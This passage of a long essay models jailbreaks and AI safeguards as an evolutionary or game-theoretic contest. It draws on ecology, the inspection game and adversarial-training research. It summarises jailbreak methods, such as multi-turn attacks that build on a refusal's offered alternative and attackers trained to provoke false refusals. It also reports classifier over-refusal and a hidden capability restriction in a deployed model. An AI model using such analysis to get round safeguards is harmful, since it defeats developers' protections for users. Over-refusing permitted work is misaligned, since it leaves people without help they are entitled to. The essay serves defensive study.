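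Farther from the threshold, the equation can predict roughly the right regime but the wrong spiral size. At a switching rate of 0.02 and a replacement rate of 0.3, it predicts a wavelength of about 106 patches, whereas Szczesny and colleagues measured 71 in their simulations. At a switching rate of 0.001, they still found stable spirals, broken arms and patterns with no arms at the replacement rates in the table, but spirals no longer annihilated one another. With no direct replacement, the spirals stayed stable for the whole simulation.

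Much of the early work, including the 2007 paper on mobility, applied the equation to populations that don't switch at all. According to Szolnoki and colleagues, this required three steps that nobody had justified mathematically. Researchers treated the ever-slower cycle of the May-Leonard model as regular, applied an approximation that holds near balance to populations far from it, and dropped some of the terms for movement. The results still matched many features of the simulations, and after adjusting one constant to fit, researchers could estimate the wavelength and speed of the waves.

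Postlethwaite and Rucklidge avoided these steps by studying the spirals without the Ginzburg-Landau equation. In their model, which has no switching, spirals could fill a large area only when the replacement rate, z, was no more than about half the removal rate, p. For example, when p was 3.2, spirals filled a square 1,000 units wide for values of z from 0.2 to 1.2. When they doubled the square's width, the spiral arms broke up at both ends of this range.

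For p = 1, their rule puts the limit at about z = 0.5, so spirals at z = 0.6 should break up, but Szczesny and colleagues had found stable spirals at that rate. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Szczesny and colleagues' smaller grids (128 patches to a side) and the small amount of switching could each hide or prevent a break-up far from the centre. "Stable" may sometimes mean only that the arms hold together as far as the edge of the simulation.

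Mobilia and colleagues varied only the rate at which individuals moved between patches, on a grid of 512 by 512 patches with no switching and no direct replacement. At a movement rate of 0.4, the spirals filled the grid. At lower rates, the spirals were smaller and their arms broke up after a few turns. The team suspects that such spirals always break up at some distance from the centre, and that a high movement rate pushes the break-up beyond the edge of the grid.

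The way individuals move can also matter. In the simulations described so far, individuals swapped places with a neighbour as readily as they moved into an empty site. When Szczesny and colleagues let them move into empty sites up to four times as readily as they swapped, with no switching, stable spirals disintegrated into small, disordered ones. The equation predicts that, near the switching threshold, the kind of movement affects only the spirals' size.

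### Why the bacterial plates showed no spirals

Three competing strains of bacteria have produced patches and no clear spirals, which may seem odd if the models are right. Real bacteria may kill and grow at rates that make spirals unstable, but two other explanations would hold even if spirals were stable.

One possible reason is that the experiments lasted only days, while Szczesny and colleagues suggest that spirals might take months to form on a petri dish. The rule for rotation makes this plausible. If p and q are each about 1 per generation and winners never replace losers directly, a spiral takes about 44 generations to turn once. At ten generations a day, that is over four days, so the static plates had time for only about one and a half turns.

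The other is size. Mobilia and colleagues simulated a grid of 64 by 64 patches at rates for which the equation predicts stable spirals. When individuals moved very little, the predicted wavelength was between one and three patches, and the simulation showed only noisy clumps. At a movement rate of 0.64, the wavelength was half the width of the grid and the spirals were easy to see. At 1.44, it was three-quarters of the width, and the spiral arms looked like nearly straight waves. Few experiments use more than 100 patches to a side, so spirals would be visible only if the bacteria moved at a rate within a limited range.

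### What long-range shortcuts do

The effect of interactions between distant members of a population is relevant to jailbreaks because people can share them online with almost anyone, whereas bacteria on a plate reach only their neighbours.

On an ordinary grid, some regions are mostly A while others are mostly B or C. If the grid is large, these differences average out, and each type's share of the whole population stays nearly constant. Szolnoki and colleagues describe how adding permanent shortcuts between distant individuals makes these shares rise and fall, however large the population is. The shortcuts may synchronize distant regions, so that their swings add up instead of averaging out. With enough shortcuts, the swings become so wide that two types always die out.

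Temporary shortcuts can have a different effect. In these models, an individual sometimes interacts with a random distant partner instead of a neighbour, and the partner changes each time. When this happens often enough, the types' shares stop oscillating and stay steady, much as they do on an ordinary grid. This is surprising because interacting with random partners seems similar to stirring, which destroys coexistence. Whether long-range links help or harm coexistence therefore depends on how many there are and whether they are fixed.

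A moderate number of temporary shortcuts, though, could endanger types that would survive with either very few or very many. The review also covers a model in which the loser of an encounter either adopts the winner's type or cuts its link to the winner and connects to someone else. As cutting becomes more likely, the outcome changes from steady shares to oscillations, then to the loss of two types, and finally back to steady shares. The review reports similar transitions for temporary shortcuts.

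## Do jailbreaks and patches form a cycle?

Jailbreaks and patches could form a cycle in two ways. A patch that stops one attack might let an older attack work again. Or a strict safeguard might drive attackers away until the developer relaxes it to reduce false refusals. If patches neither reopen old attacks nor increase false refusals, the contest escalates instead of cycling.

Even a true cycle would differ from the one among bacteria, because attackers and defenders don't compete for the same thing.

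### Two sides instead of three rivals

The three strains of *E. coli* compete for the same food and space, so when the resistant strain outgrows the producer, it takes the producer's place. Jailbreaks and safeguards are two separate populations. Attackers choose among jailbreaks and developers choose among safeguards, so a successful jailbreak doesn't take a safeguard's place. How well a type does in one population still depends on the mix of types in the other, and the equations for three strains sharing one habitat don't describe that.

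A two-sided contest can become rock-paper-scissors if people can change sides. *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (Perc, Donnay and Helbing, 2013) simulated a grid of criminals, inspectors and ordinary people who switched roles according to what earned more. Criminals beat ordinary people by robbing them, inspectors beat criminals by fining them, and ordinary people beat inspectors because they don't pay for inspections. When inspection was cheap and crime not too tempting, the three roles kept replacing one another in a cycle across the grid. When inspection cost more or crime was more tempting, the cycle ended, often with ordinary people dying out.

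All three roles in that model compete for the same sites. If jailbreaks worked this way, a developer whose safeguard failed would become an attacker, which doesn't happen.

A table describes the contest better, with a row for each attack, a column for each safeguard, and the result of each pairing in the cells. A side's best response is the attack or safeguard that does best against the one the other side is using now. The contest is cyclic if a series of best responses leads back to where it began.

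### Two tables, one cyclic and one not

Suppose there are three attacks and three safeguards, and each safeguard fails against exactly one attack.

| | Safeguard 1 | Safeguard 2 | Safeguard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Attack 2 | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Attack 3 | Fails | Fails | Works |

If the developer runs Safeguard 1, attackers use Attack 1. The developer switches to Safeguard 2, and attackers switch to Attack 2. Safeguard 3 stops that, but Attack 3 gets through. The developer can stop Attack 3 by going back to Safeguard 1, and then Attack 1 works again. (The developer could also go back as soon as Attack 2 appears, which makes a shorter loop.)

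No pair of fixed choices is stable here, because one side always wants to change. The only stable arrangement is for both sides to choose at random, picking each option with probability one third. An attack then works a third of the time even if one side changes its choices, so neither side can gain by changing. Game theorists call such an arrangement a Nash equilibrium, and they call a random choice with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy.

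The loop exists only because the developer replaces one safeguard with another. If the developer ran Safeguards 1 and 2 together, all three attacks would fail. Developers do combine safeguards, so this table can apply only where combining them is difficult. It can be difficult because false refusals add up, and because refusal training changes the model itself, so a later round may undo part of an earlier one. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, note that updates and fine-tuning can accidentally open new loopholes. A developer can reduce this risk by testing every patch against both old and new attacks.

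Now suppose that each new safeguard also blocks everything its predecessors blocked.

| | Safeguard 1 | Safeguard 2 | Safeguard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attack 2 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Attack 3 | Works | Works | Fails |

Attack 2 defeats Safeguard 1, so the developer moves to Safeguard 2. Attack 3 defeats Safeguard 2, so the developer moves to Safeguard 3. Neither side ever has a reason to return to an earlier attack or safeguard, so the contest escalates to Safeguard 3 and stays there unless someone invents a fourth attack.

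From the outside, the two contests could look the same until someone tries old attacks on new safeguards.

### The same two tables in hosts and parasites

Biologists have studied both patterns in parasites and their hosts. *Human Management of a Wild Plant Modulates the Evolutionary Dynamics* (2016), a study of resistance to a plant virus, distinguishes them by whether there is a hierarchy. In the gene-for-gene model, some resistance genes are better than others because they protect against more kinds of parasite, and some parasites can infect more kinds of host. In the matching-alleles model, every type is good against some opponents and bad against others.

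The cyclic table is a matching-alleles model, with attacks as parasites and safeguards as hosts. A parasite can infect only hosts whose genes it matches, so parasites that match the most common host spread the most, and rare hosts do better.

The escalation table has the hierarchy of a gene-for-gene model, but in the simplest version of that model the parasite is ahead. *Epistatic Interactions Alter Dynamics of Multilocus Gene-for-Gene Coevolution* (2007) explains that this version has two kinds of host and two kinds of parasite. Infection succeeds in three of the four pairings and fails only when the less capable parasite meets the resistant host. In the escalation table the defender is ahead, but only because the table stops at the third safeguard.

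*Infection genetics* (Agrawal and Lively, 2002) treats the matching-alleles and gene-for-gene models as two ends of a continuum, described by a number *a* that is 0 for pure matching-alleles and 1 for pure gene-for-gene. In between, a parasite with a broad range can infect the less resistant hosts, but less successfully than a parasite that specialises in them. Agrawal and Lively simulated the gene frequencies for 5,000 generations. When *a* was 1 and resistance did not reduce the host's fitness, resistance took over completely and the frequencies did not cycle. When *a* was even slightly below 1, they cycled. At 0.5, the swings in host gene frequencies were slightly larger than under pure matching-alleles.

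For jailbreaks, *a* below 1 would mean that the newest attack still works on an old safeguard, but less well than the attack designed for that safeguard. This seems plausible, since an elaborate attack can fail in more ways. The escalation table may therefore be closer to a cycle than it looks.

Costs can also turn escalation into a cycle. In Agrawal and Lively's pure gene-for-gene simulations, the populations cycled when both resistance and the ability to overcome it were costly:

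1. When nearly every parasite can infect every host, resistance is useless and still costs something, so hosts without it spread.
2. Parasites then no longer need their costly ability to overcome resistance, so simpler parasites spread.
3. Resistance works against these simpler parasites, so resistant hosts spread.
4. The ability to overcome resistance pays again, and the cycle starts over.

Biologists have had trouble confirming that these costs exist. Agrawal and Lively cite several studies that measured them and many that looked for them and found none. Still, escalation can't always continue. In *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, a review of 219 theoretical papers, Buckingham and Ashby (2022) describe an experiment in which bacteria and the viruses that infect them began with an arms race and later moved to fluctuations. They also warn that a fluctuation can look like an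 arms race over a short period.

Safeguards have an obvious cost in false refusals, which makes the gene-for-gene cycle worth translating.

### A cycle of strict and lax safeguards

The most plausible true cycle for jailbreaks involves only two attacker moves and two defender moves. A lax safeguard invites attacks, which lead the developer to make it strict. The strict safeguard drives attackers away, and then its false refusals seem pointless, so the developer relaxes it again.

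The numbers in this example are invented. A strict safeguard blocks every attack, but the defender loses 1 point to false refusals. With a lax safeguard, the defender loses nothing unless an attack succeeds, in which case the defender loses 20 points. The attacker loses 1 point for each attempt and gains 5 if it succeeds, for a net gain of 4.

| | Lax safeguard | Strict safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker +4, defender −20 | Attacker −1, defender −1 |
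| No attack | Attacker 0, defender 0 | Attacker 0, defender −1 |

No cell in the table is stable. In each one, either the attacker or the defender would do better by changing strategy, and these changes form a cycle.

To find the equilibrium, let x be the attack rate, meaning the share of potential attackers who make an attempt. A lax safeguard costs the defender 20x on average and a strict one costs 1. The two are equally good when

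20x = 1, so x = 5%.

Let y be the share of the time that the safeguard is strict. An attempt succeeds with probability 1 − y, so attacking and staying away are equally good when

5(1 − y) = 1, so y = 80%.

The safeguard is therefore lax 20% of the time. The share of attempted attacks that succeed is also 20%, and 1% of potential attackers succeed.

This is a version of the inspection game, which social scientists use to study crime and policing. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the general formulas for its equilibrium. If an inspection costs k and catching a criminal earns the inspector r, the equilibrium crime rate is k/r. If an undetected crime gains g and the penalty is p, the equilibrium inspection rate is g/p. With k = 1, r = 20, g = 4 and p = 5, these formulas give the same 5% and 80%.

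### Why each side's rate depends on the other's payoffs

The 5% attack rate depends only on the developer's costs, and the 20% rate of laxness depends only on the attacker's. The attack rate can stay constant only where the developer has no reason to change its behavior. If fewer than 5% of potential attackers attacked, the developer would save money by relaxing its safeguards, and attacks would rise again. If more than 5% attacked, the developer would become stricter.

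This has odd consequences for policy.

| Change | Attack rate | Time lax | Successes per 1,000 potential attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| An attempt costs 2 instead of 1 | 5% | 40% | 20 |
| A successful attack costs the defender 40 | 2.5% | 20% | 5 |
| Strictness costs 0.5 | 2.5% | 20% | 5 |

Making attacks take more effort leaves the attack rate unchanged but doubles the number of successes, because the developer responds by using a strict safeguard 60% of the time instead of 80%. This looser policy benefits legitimate users. Halving the burden of strictness halves both the attack rate and the number of successes.

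Anthropic has raised the cost of some attempts by charging users for certain requests that classifiers block before the AI answers. According to its help pages as of September 2026, the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and applies to biology and two other categories where the company's false refusal rates are lowest. In the model, whether a higher cost reduces attacks depends on how the developer reacts. If the safeguard stayed strict 80% of the time, doubling the cost of an attempt would make attackers lose on average, and they would stop. They would also stop if an attempt cost more than the payoff of 5 for success, however lax the safeguard was.

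Ishikawa and Fontanari found that penalties matter more when populations are finite and people learn by copying others who do better. Chance then pushes the population away from the equilibrium until only one behaviour survives on each side. In their simulations, crime was likely to disappear when penalties were either high or only slightly above the gain from crime, and it did best when penalties were moderate.

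They also studied a case that resembles AI security, with very few inspectors and very many citizens. If crime started out rare, it ended up universal. The inspectors quickly stopped inspecting, which left no active inspector for the others to copy. This doesn't predict what will happen with jailbreaks, because a developer can make a safeguard strict again without a strict rival to imitate.

### Has the strict-lax cycle happened?

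Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 includes parts of the loop. An attack led to stricter safeguards, and pressure to relax them began at once. The classifier that the company added after the Amazon report increased false refusals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), the company promised to keep refining the safeguards to reduce these refusals.

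Anthropic did relax its safeguards in biology. It had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, and narrowed the classifier two months later. But the strictness came before any reported attack, and the relaxation did not follow a lull in attacks. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In the rock-paper-scissors model, this looks more like a reduction in the burden that strictness places on legitimate users than a return to laxness.

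User complaints can make a developer act quickly. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported an outcry over a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 that made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction.

None of these episodes shows a full strict-lax cycle, in which attackers also leave because a safeguard is strict and return because it is lax. Such a cycle may be less likely for the most dangerous requests. If a successful attack would be a million times worse for the developer than strictness, the developer should stay strict unless fewer than one potential attacker in a million is attacking. No developer could measure a rate that low, so a quiet period would be a poor reason to relax. The cycle is more plausible for moderate harms, where developers can see both the attacks and the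 complaints about strictness.

### What strictness costs now

The ratio of 1 to 20 is a guess, because nobody seems to have published estimates of the harm from false refusals and from successful jailbreaks in the same units. Measurements of how often safeguards intervene exist, but they use different denominators.

Fable 5's classifiers sent users to a less capable model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to early Anthropic data reported in Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* (2026). The article notes that this average means little to someone whose ordinary work sets off the classifiers. The figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which is a share of queries, of which a session can contain many, and comes from a trial with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Constitutional Classifiers++ system also added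 3.5% to the computing required.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Strictness is therefore adjustable, unlike in the two-column table.

Better design can also make strict safeguards less disruptive to users. In the newer classifier system that Anthropic describes, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier can flag exchanges very readily without annoying users, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Sending a blocked request to a weaker model has a similar effect, since the user still gets some answer. If strictness keeps becoming less disruptive, the developer has less reason to return to laxness, and the cycle becomes much weaker.

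### Why learning can go in circles

An equilibrium describes a point where neither side wants to change. It doesn't follow that two sides who learn from experience will get there. Suppose that attackers and defenders gradually shift towards whatever has been paying better. In the strict-lax game, the replicator equations for the two populations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4 − 5y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(20x − 1).

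Attacks increase when the safeguard is strict less than 80% of the time, and strictness increases when the attack rate is above 5%. Multiplying out the rates of change shows that the quantity

x(1 − x)¹⁹ · y⁴(1 − y)

never changes. It plays the same part as the product of the three shares in a rock-paper-scissors game where wins and losses are equal. The two rates circle the equilibrium on a closed orbit and never reach it.

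For example, if the attack rate starts at 20% and the safeguard is strict 80% of the time, strictness rises to about 99% while attacks decline. The attack rate eventually falls to about 0.3%. By then strictness is also declining, and it drops to about 38% before the growing number of attacks pushes it up again. Over a full cycle, the attack rate averages exactly 5% and strictness exactly 80%, so someone who looked only at the averages would think the contest had settled.

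*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that a large family of learning rules behaves this way in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Under these rules, each player keeps a running score of how well every move would have done so far and plays the moves with higher scores more often. A smoothing term keeps the player from always choosing the move with the highest score. The family includes the replicator equation and several standard machine learning methods.

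Their theorem covers games that have an equilibrium in which both players use all their moves, as in the cyclic table. From almost any starting point, play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it began. This happens because a player's scores change at a rate that depends only on what the opponent does. A set of possible starting scores can therefore move and stretch, but its volume stays constant, so it can't shrink to a point as it would if play converged to the equilibrium. A second constant quantity keeps the differences between scores from growing without limit, so play has to keep coming back.

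But players who learn in this way stop using moves that are not part of any equilibrium. In the escalation table, the developer uses Safeguard 3 in every equilibrium, so a developer who learned in this way would end up using it. The same learners would settle in this table but circle in the other, so circling depends on the game as well as the players.

The theorem assumes that both sides adjust continuously, but developers release patches in steps, and in many kinds of AI training the attacker and defender take turns.

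### When taking turns fails

Two players who take turns responding to each other can go in circles even in a game that has a stable solution. In adversarial training, the standard procedure for making a classifier robust, an attacker changes inputs to fool the current classifier, the developer retrains it on the changed inputs, and the two steps repeat. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this procedure may never settle, even for a simple classifier that adds up weighted features.

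Weak clues cause the trouble. For example, a feature might average +0.2 for safe messages and −0.2 for dangerous ones, while an attacker can shift it by up to 0.5 in either direction.

1. The classifier treats high values as a sign of safety.
2. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.5 in safe messages and raises it by 0.5 in dangerous ones. The averages become −0.3 and +0.3.
3. The developer retrains on these examples, and the classifier now treats high values as a sign of *danger*.
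4. The attacker reverses the shifts, the averages become +0.7 and −0.7, and the next round of training flips the classifier back.

Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust when the attacker can shift it by at least its average. They proved that the weight of such a feature never stays positive or stays negative from one round of training to the next. If there are enough of these features, the classifier keeps relying on them and never converges.

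The game nevertheless has a stable solution, which is to ignore the non-robust features. Alternating training misses it because each new classifier is trained against the attack on the previous one. For simple classifiers of this kind, one can calculate the worst attack on any candidate in advance. Choosing the candidate that does best against its own worst attack leads to the robust solution.

The proof covers small changes to numerical inputs, so it doesn't show that patches to language models cycle. It does identify a mistake a safety team could make, which is training only against the latest successful attack. The resulting patch may stop that jailbreak but work poorly against an older one.

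### How researchers model jailbreak defence

Recent papers on jailbreaks make different assumptions about who moves first, what each side wants, and whether each side is an individual or a population. These assumptions largely determine whether a paper's model can have a cycle.

Han and Zhu make the defender a leader, who commits to a policy, and the attacker a follower, who sees each response and chooses the next prompt. This models attacks that unfold over a conversation. In their example, a model declines a request but offers a safer alternative, and the attacker uses that reply to write a follow-up that succeeds. They therefore distinguish a safe response from a safe neighbourhood. If a prompt fails but many similar prompts would work, the defender has only been lucky. Their proposed defence simulates an attacker's search and blocks the surrounding prompts in advance.

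Their payoffs leave out false refusals. The defender loses 1 if a jailbreak succeeds and nothing otherwise, so being strict has no downside and the strict-lax cycle can't arise.

Leadership could break that cycle even when being strict hurts the developer. Suppose the developer in the invented example commits to being strict slightly more than 80% of the time, on an unpredictable schedule. Attacking then loses money on average, so attackers who believe the commitment stay away. The developer loses about 0.8 to false refusals, compared with an average loss of 1 at the equilibrium. It keeps this advantage only if it doesn't relax when the attacks stop, because relaxing keeps the cycle going.

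Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the contest isn't zero-sum. They train two language models against each other. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and the defender tries to answer the harmless ones helpfully and give safe alternatives to the harmful ones. The attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it learns to cause false refusals as well as jailbreaks. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which would teach the defender little.

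Paulus and colleagues train both models at the same time because taking turns could be unstable. They also generate training examples from a running average of each model's recent versions, which made training more stable. They show that an idealised version of the game has exactly one equilibrium. This version penalises both models for straying far from their starting points and lets the defender choose the best response to each prompt separately. Improving one response therefore never makes another worse, so a patch never makes an old jailbreak work again.

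That is a strong assumption, because training a real model on one prompt changes its responses to others. The ideal response in the proof also depends on whether the original request was harmful, which a deployed model can only infer from the wording. When a harmless user and an attacker might send the same words, the best response depends on how common attackers are, and there is again a choice between strict and lax.

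Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose the setup closest to the two populations of ecology. A population of jailbreaks evolves against a population of safeguards, using a method developed for military simulations. Every jailbreak is tested against every safeguard, and the results go into a table like the ones above. One population then evolves for several generations while the other stays fixed, and then they switch roles.

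Scoring each safeguard against the whole population of attacks should help developers avoid preparing only for the latest one. In the cyclic table, each safeguard scores two out of three across all the attacks. A developer who has just seen Attack 1 therefore has no reason to abandon the others for Safeguard 2, even though it looks perfect against that attack.

Raj and Deb also keep several goals separate instead of combining them into one score. A jailbreak should succeed and be hard to detect, while a safeguard should block harmful responses and rarely refuse legitimate requests. Each population can then retain a range of compromises between its goals, from lax to strict. To measure how much the contest reduces each side's performance, they would compare attackers' success rate with their rate against an unprotected model, and a safeguard's performance with how well it does when every user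 is honest.

This proposal has not yet been tested on language models. A full table for 100 jailbreaks and 100 safeguards would take 10,000 tests per generation, each needing at least one call to a language model. Raj and Deb also leave open whether the populations would settle down or become unstable as their numbers grow. Evolution would keep adding new attacks and safeguards, so a loop among the old ones might not last long enough to matter.

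## What happens when competitors can invent new moves?

The classic models have three types and never add a fourth. In models where new types keep arriving, loops are rare if each new type is a slightly altered copy of an existing one. Loops are more common when new types are unrelated to existing ones, and probably also when a type can improve against one rival only by getting worse against another.

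Unlike bacteria, attackers and developers can also design moves, anticipate replies, copy strangers and save moves they no longer use. Some of these abilities make a cycle less likely, and others make one harder to end.

### A population that produces its own rivals

To find out how often loops arise by themselves, Park, Pichugin and Traulsen (2020), in *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?*, simulated a well-mixed population that starts with a single type. Three things can happen to an individual:

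- It reproduces, at rate 0.9. One birth in 100,000 produces a new type.
- It dies of causes unrelated to competition, at rate 0.4.
- It dies in competition with another individual. For an individual of type i facing one of type j, the rate is α + exp(−Aᵢⱼ), where Aᵢⱼ is the payoff to i.

A higher payoff therefore means a lower risk of death. The constant α is tiny and the same for every pair, and it keeps the population from growing forever.

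A new type inherits its parent's payoffs with random noise added. If the parent earns 7 against some rival, the new type might earn 6.4 or 7.9. The rival's payoff against the new type is likewise its payoff against the parent plus noise. High payoffs carry no penalty, so they rise over time and the population grows.

Rock-paper-scissors loops can form as a population grows. When there are only two types and one dominates, the other soon disappears, so a third type has to arrive before that happens. In a large population, mutants appear often enough for one to arrive in time.

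Type i dominates type j if i does better than j against both types. Some pairs have no dominant type, because the two types coexist or because whichever starts out more common wins. Park and colleagues looked at triplets in which every pair had a dominant type, and checked whether each triplet formed a loop or a ranking. Of the 5,000 populations they simulated, 4,889 survived. Once the numbers had settled, about 1 in 30 of these triplets was a loop.

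### Why loops seldom form

If a coin toss decided which type dominated in each pair, 1 in 4 triplets would form a loop, because two of the eight possible outcomes are loops. Two things lower the figure to 1 in 30.

The three pairings are not independent, because each type's payoff against its own kind affects two of them. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then C must earn the highest payoff against A, A the next highest and B the lowest. Random payoffs fall in that order one time in six. The payoffs against B and against C must each fall in one particular order too, so the chance of this loop is 1/216. The loop can also run in the other direction, which brings the total to 2/216.

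A ranking has looser requirements than a loop. If A beats both others and B beats C, A's payoff against itself only has to be the highest of the three earned against A (one chance in three), and C's payoff against itself only has to be the lowest of the three earned against C (also one in three). Only the payoffs against B need a full order (one in six). Each ranking therefore has a 1/54 chance, and the six possible rankings together have a 24/216 chance. Loops make up 2 of every 26 cases that produce either a loop or a ranking, or 1 in 13.

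Inheritance explains the rest. Suppose A has a mutant offspring, A′, and both compete with an unrelated type B. In a loop, A and A′ must have opposite results against B, but A′ has nearly the same payoffs as A, so if B beats one, it probably beats the other. When Park and colleagues simulated this case, only about 1 in 50 triplets was a loop.

For the same reason, three types are more likely to form a loop if most of their mutations happened after all three lineages had separated. Loops formed in 1 in 6 triplets with the most favourable family tree, and in fewer than 1 in 1,000 with the least favourable.

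Loops were rare because they seldom formed, not because they broke quickly. Loops and rankings both lasted about five mutation events on average.

The simulated populations still contained many types, because new types arrived faster than competition removed old ones. Park and colleagues did not model space, and they think including it could make loops more common.

### Why similar competitors usually form a ranking

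In *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, Cebra and Strang (2024) proved a general version of this simulation finding for contests in which small changes to a competitor cause small changes in its results.

Describe each competitor by a list of traits. If x and y are similar enough, the advantage of x over y is approximately g·x − g·y, where g shows how much each trait helps. This is a difference between two ratings. Around any loop of three, the differences cancel:

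(g·x − g·y) + (g·y − g·z) + (g·z − g·x) = 0.

The three differences in ratings can't all be positive, so they alone can't make x beat y, y beat z and z beat x. Only the error in the approximation can produce such a loop, and that error shrinks faster than the differences in ratings as competitors become more alike.

An exception occurs when the population gathers at a point where no small change helps. There, g is zero and the ratings vanish, so loops can persist among very similar competitors, provided they differ in more than one trait.

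Jailbreaks may not meet the condition about small changes. A slight rewording can turn a failed prompt into a successful one, just as small changes to the code of the fighting programs in *Digital Red Queen* could drastically alter a battle. The theorem applies better to gradual differences, such as how strictly a classifier is set.

### How rare are loops in nature?

Park and colleagues cite *Co-occurring soil bacteria exhibit a robust competitive hierarchy* (2017), in which Higgins, Friedman and colleagues studied 20 strains of bacteria from a single grain of soil. Only 3 of almost 1,000 triplets were cyclic, and the strains formed a strong ranking in several environments. When the researchers grew all 20 strains together, only three survived.

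Three in 1,000 is close to the rate in the simulations, where 0.36% of all triplets were loops, including triplets in which some pairs had no dominant type. But the simulated types had evolved from one another, while the soil strains only shared a location. Something other than inheritance, perhaps a general advantage such as fast growth, may have kept loops rare among the soil strains.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Kuhn and colleagues' statement that cyclic dominance is widespread among microbes. The evidence on plants is also mixed. Park and colleagues cite some studies that found few loops and others that found widespread competition without a clear ranking.

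Species can also coexist without loops. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026) report in *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* that in some stable microbial communities, 60–70% of the species pairs can't coexist on their own. Experimenters have observed this in communities with no rock-paper-scissors loops, and Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi reproduced it in simulations that began with 80 species with random effects on one another. A weak competitor could survive because other species held back its strongest rival. The persistence of many kinds of jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that they form a cycle.

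### Dice that keep evolving

In a different model, evolution produces and sustains loops. In *Emerging Diversity in a Population of Evolving Intransitive Dice*, Kirkegaard and Sneppen (2022) represent each individual as a die whose numbers are its genes. When two dice meet, both roll, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.

Dice can form loops even if their numbers have the same total. These three each add up to 21:

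| Die | Sides | Beats | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | B | 21 times in 36 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | C | 21 times in 36 |
| C | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | A | 25 times in 36 |

A mutation raises or lowers one side of a die by 1. The sides can't add up to more than those of a standard die, so once a die reaches that limit, one side can go up only after another goes down. Very similar dice count as one species and don't compete with each other.

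The simulations began with 10,000 identical dice. When mutations were rare, one species and its close variants dominated. When mutations were frequent, many species appeared, and they rose and fell in loops, mostly of five species or fewer. The loops eventually ended, sometimes because a species died out by chance and sometimes because a new die beat every member of the loop.

Kirkegaard and Sneppen then let the mutation rate evolve. In a contest with a fixed ranking, the best type does best if it stops mutating, and diversity collapses. But most populations of larger dice kept a high mutation rate for a long time, because a species that stopped mutating eventually met a die that beat it. Others dropped suddenly to a low rate and hardly ever recovered.

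The model differs from that of Park and colleagues in at least two important ways:

- **Limits on improvement:** The dice have a fixed maximum total, whereas payoffs in the other model can rise without any cost. This may not explain the whole difference, because loops stayed rare when Park and colleagues rescaled the payoffs to keep types from becoming nearly equal.
- **The supply of new types:** At a mutation rate of 0.1, about 1,000 of the 10,000 dice mutate at each step. In the other model, even the largest possible population produces only about one new type per unit of time.

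The papers also measure different things. Kirkegaard and Sneppen mainly counted species, while Park and colleagues counted loops among triplets.

Safeguards resemble the dice if users will tolerate only a certain number of false refusals. A developer who has reached that limit can become stricter about one kind of request only by becoming more lenient about another, which may let an old jailbreak work again. But better classifiers reduce false refusals, which is like raising the dice's maximum total. As long as classifiers keep improving, a developer can become stricter about every kind of request at once.

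### Games that mix skill with cycles

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the games people enjoy combine a ranking by skill with loops of styles that beat one another. Such a game can be pictured as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the variety of styles in these loops. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again at the top, where skill matters more than style.

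To test this, they collected about 1,000 strategies for each of several games, mostly from programs of varying strength, and worked out how each did against the others. They then found the Nash equilibrium, put the strategies in it into a top group, removed that group, and repeated the process until no strategies were left. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves fall into one group, while in a pure ranking each strategy is alone in its group.

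For games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the groups were largest at middling levels of skill. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in records from online chess. In Colonel Blotto, a game that theorists use to study how to divide forces among battlefields, the groups instead kept growing as skill increased.

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that long games contain very large loops. Two players can use their early moves to signal which strategies they are following, then play the rest of the game so that the winner matches a table chosen in advance. The table can contain any pattern, including a loop. Go has room for a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible person would play these strategies, so a loop somewhere among all possible moves is weak evidence of a loop among the moves in use.

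A later result in Go challenges the idea that rock-paper-scissors loops fade at the highest skill levels. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. Amateurs can beat the adversary but lose to KataGo, so the three form a loop.

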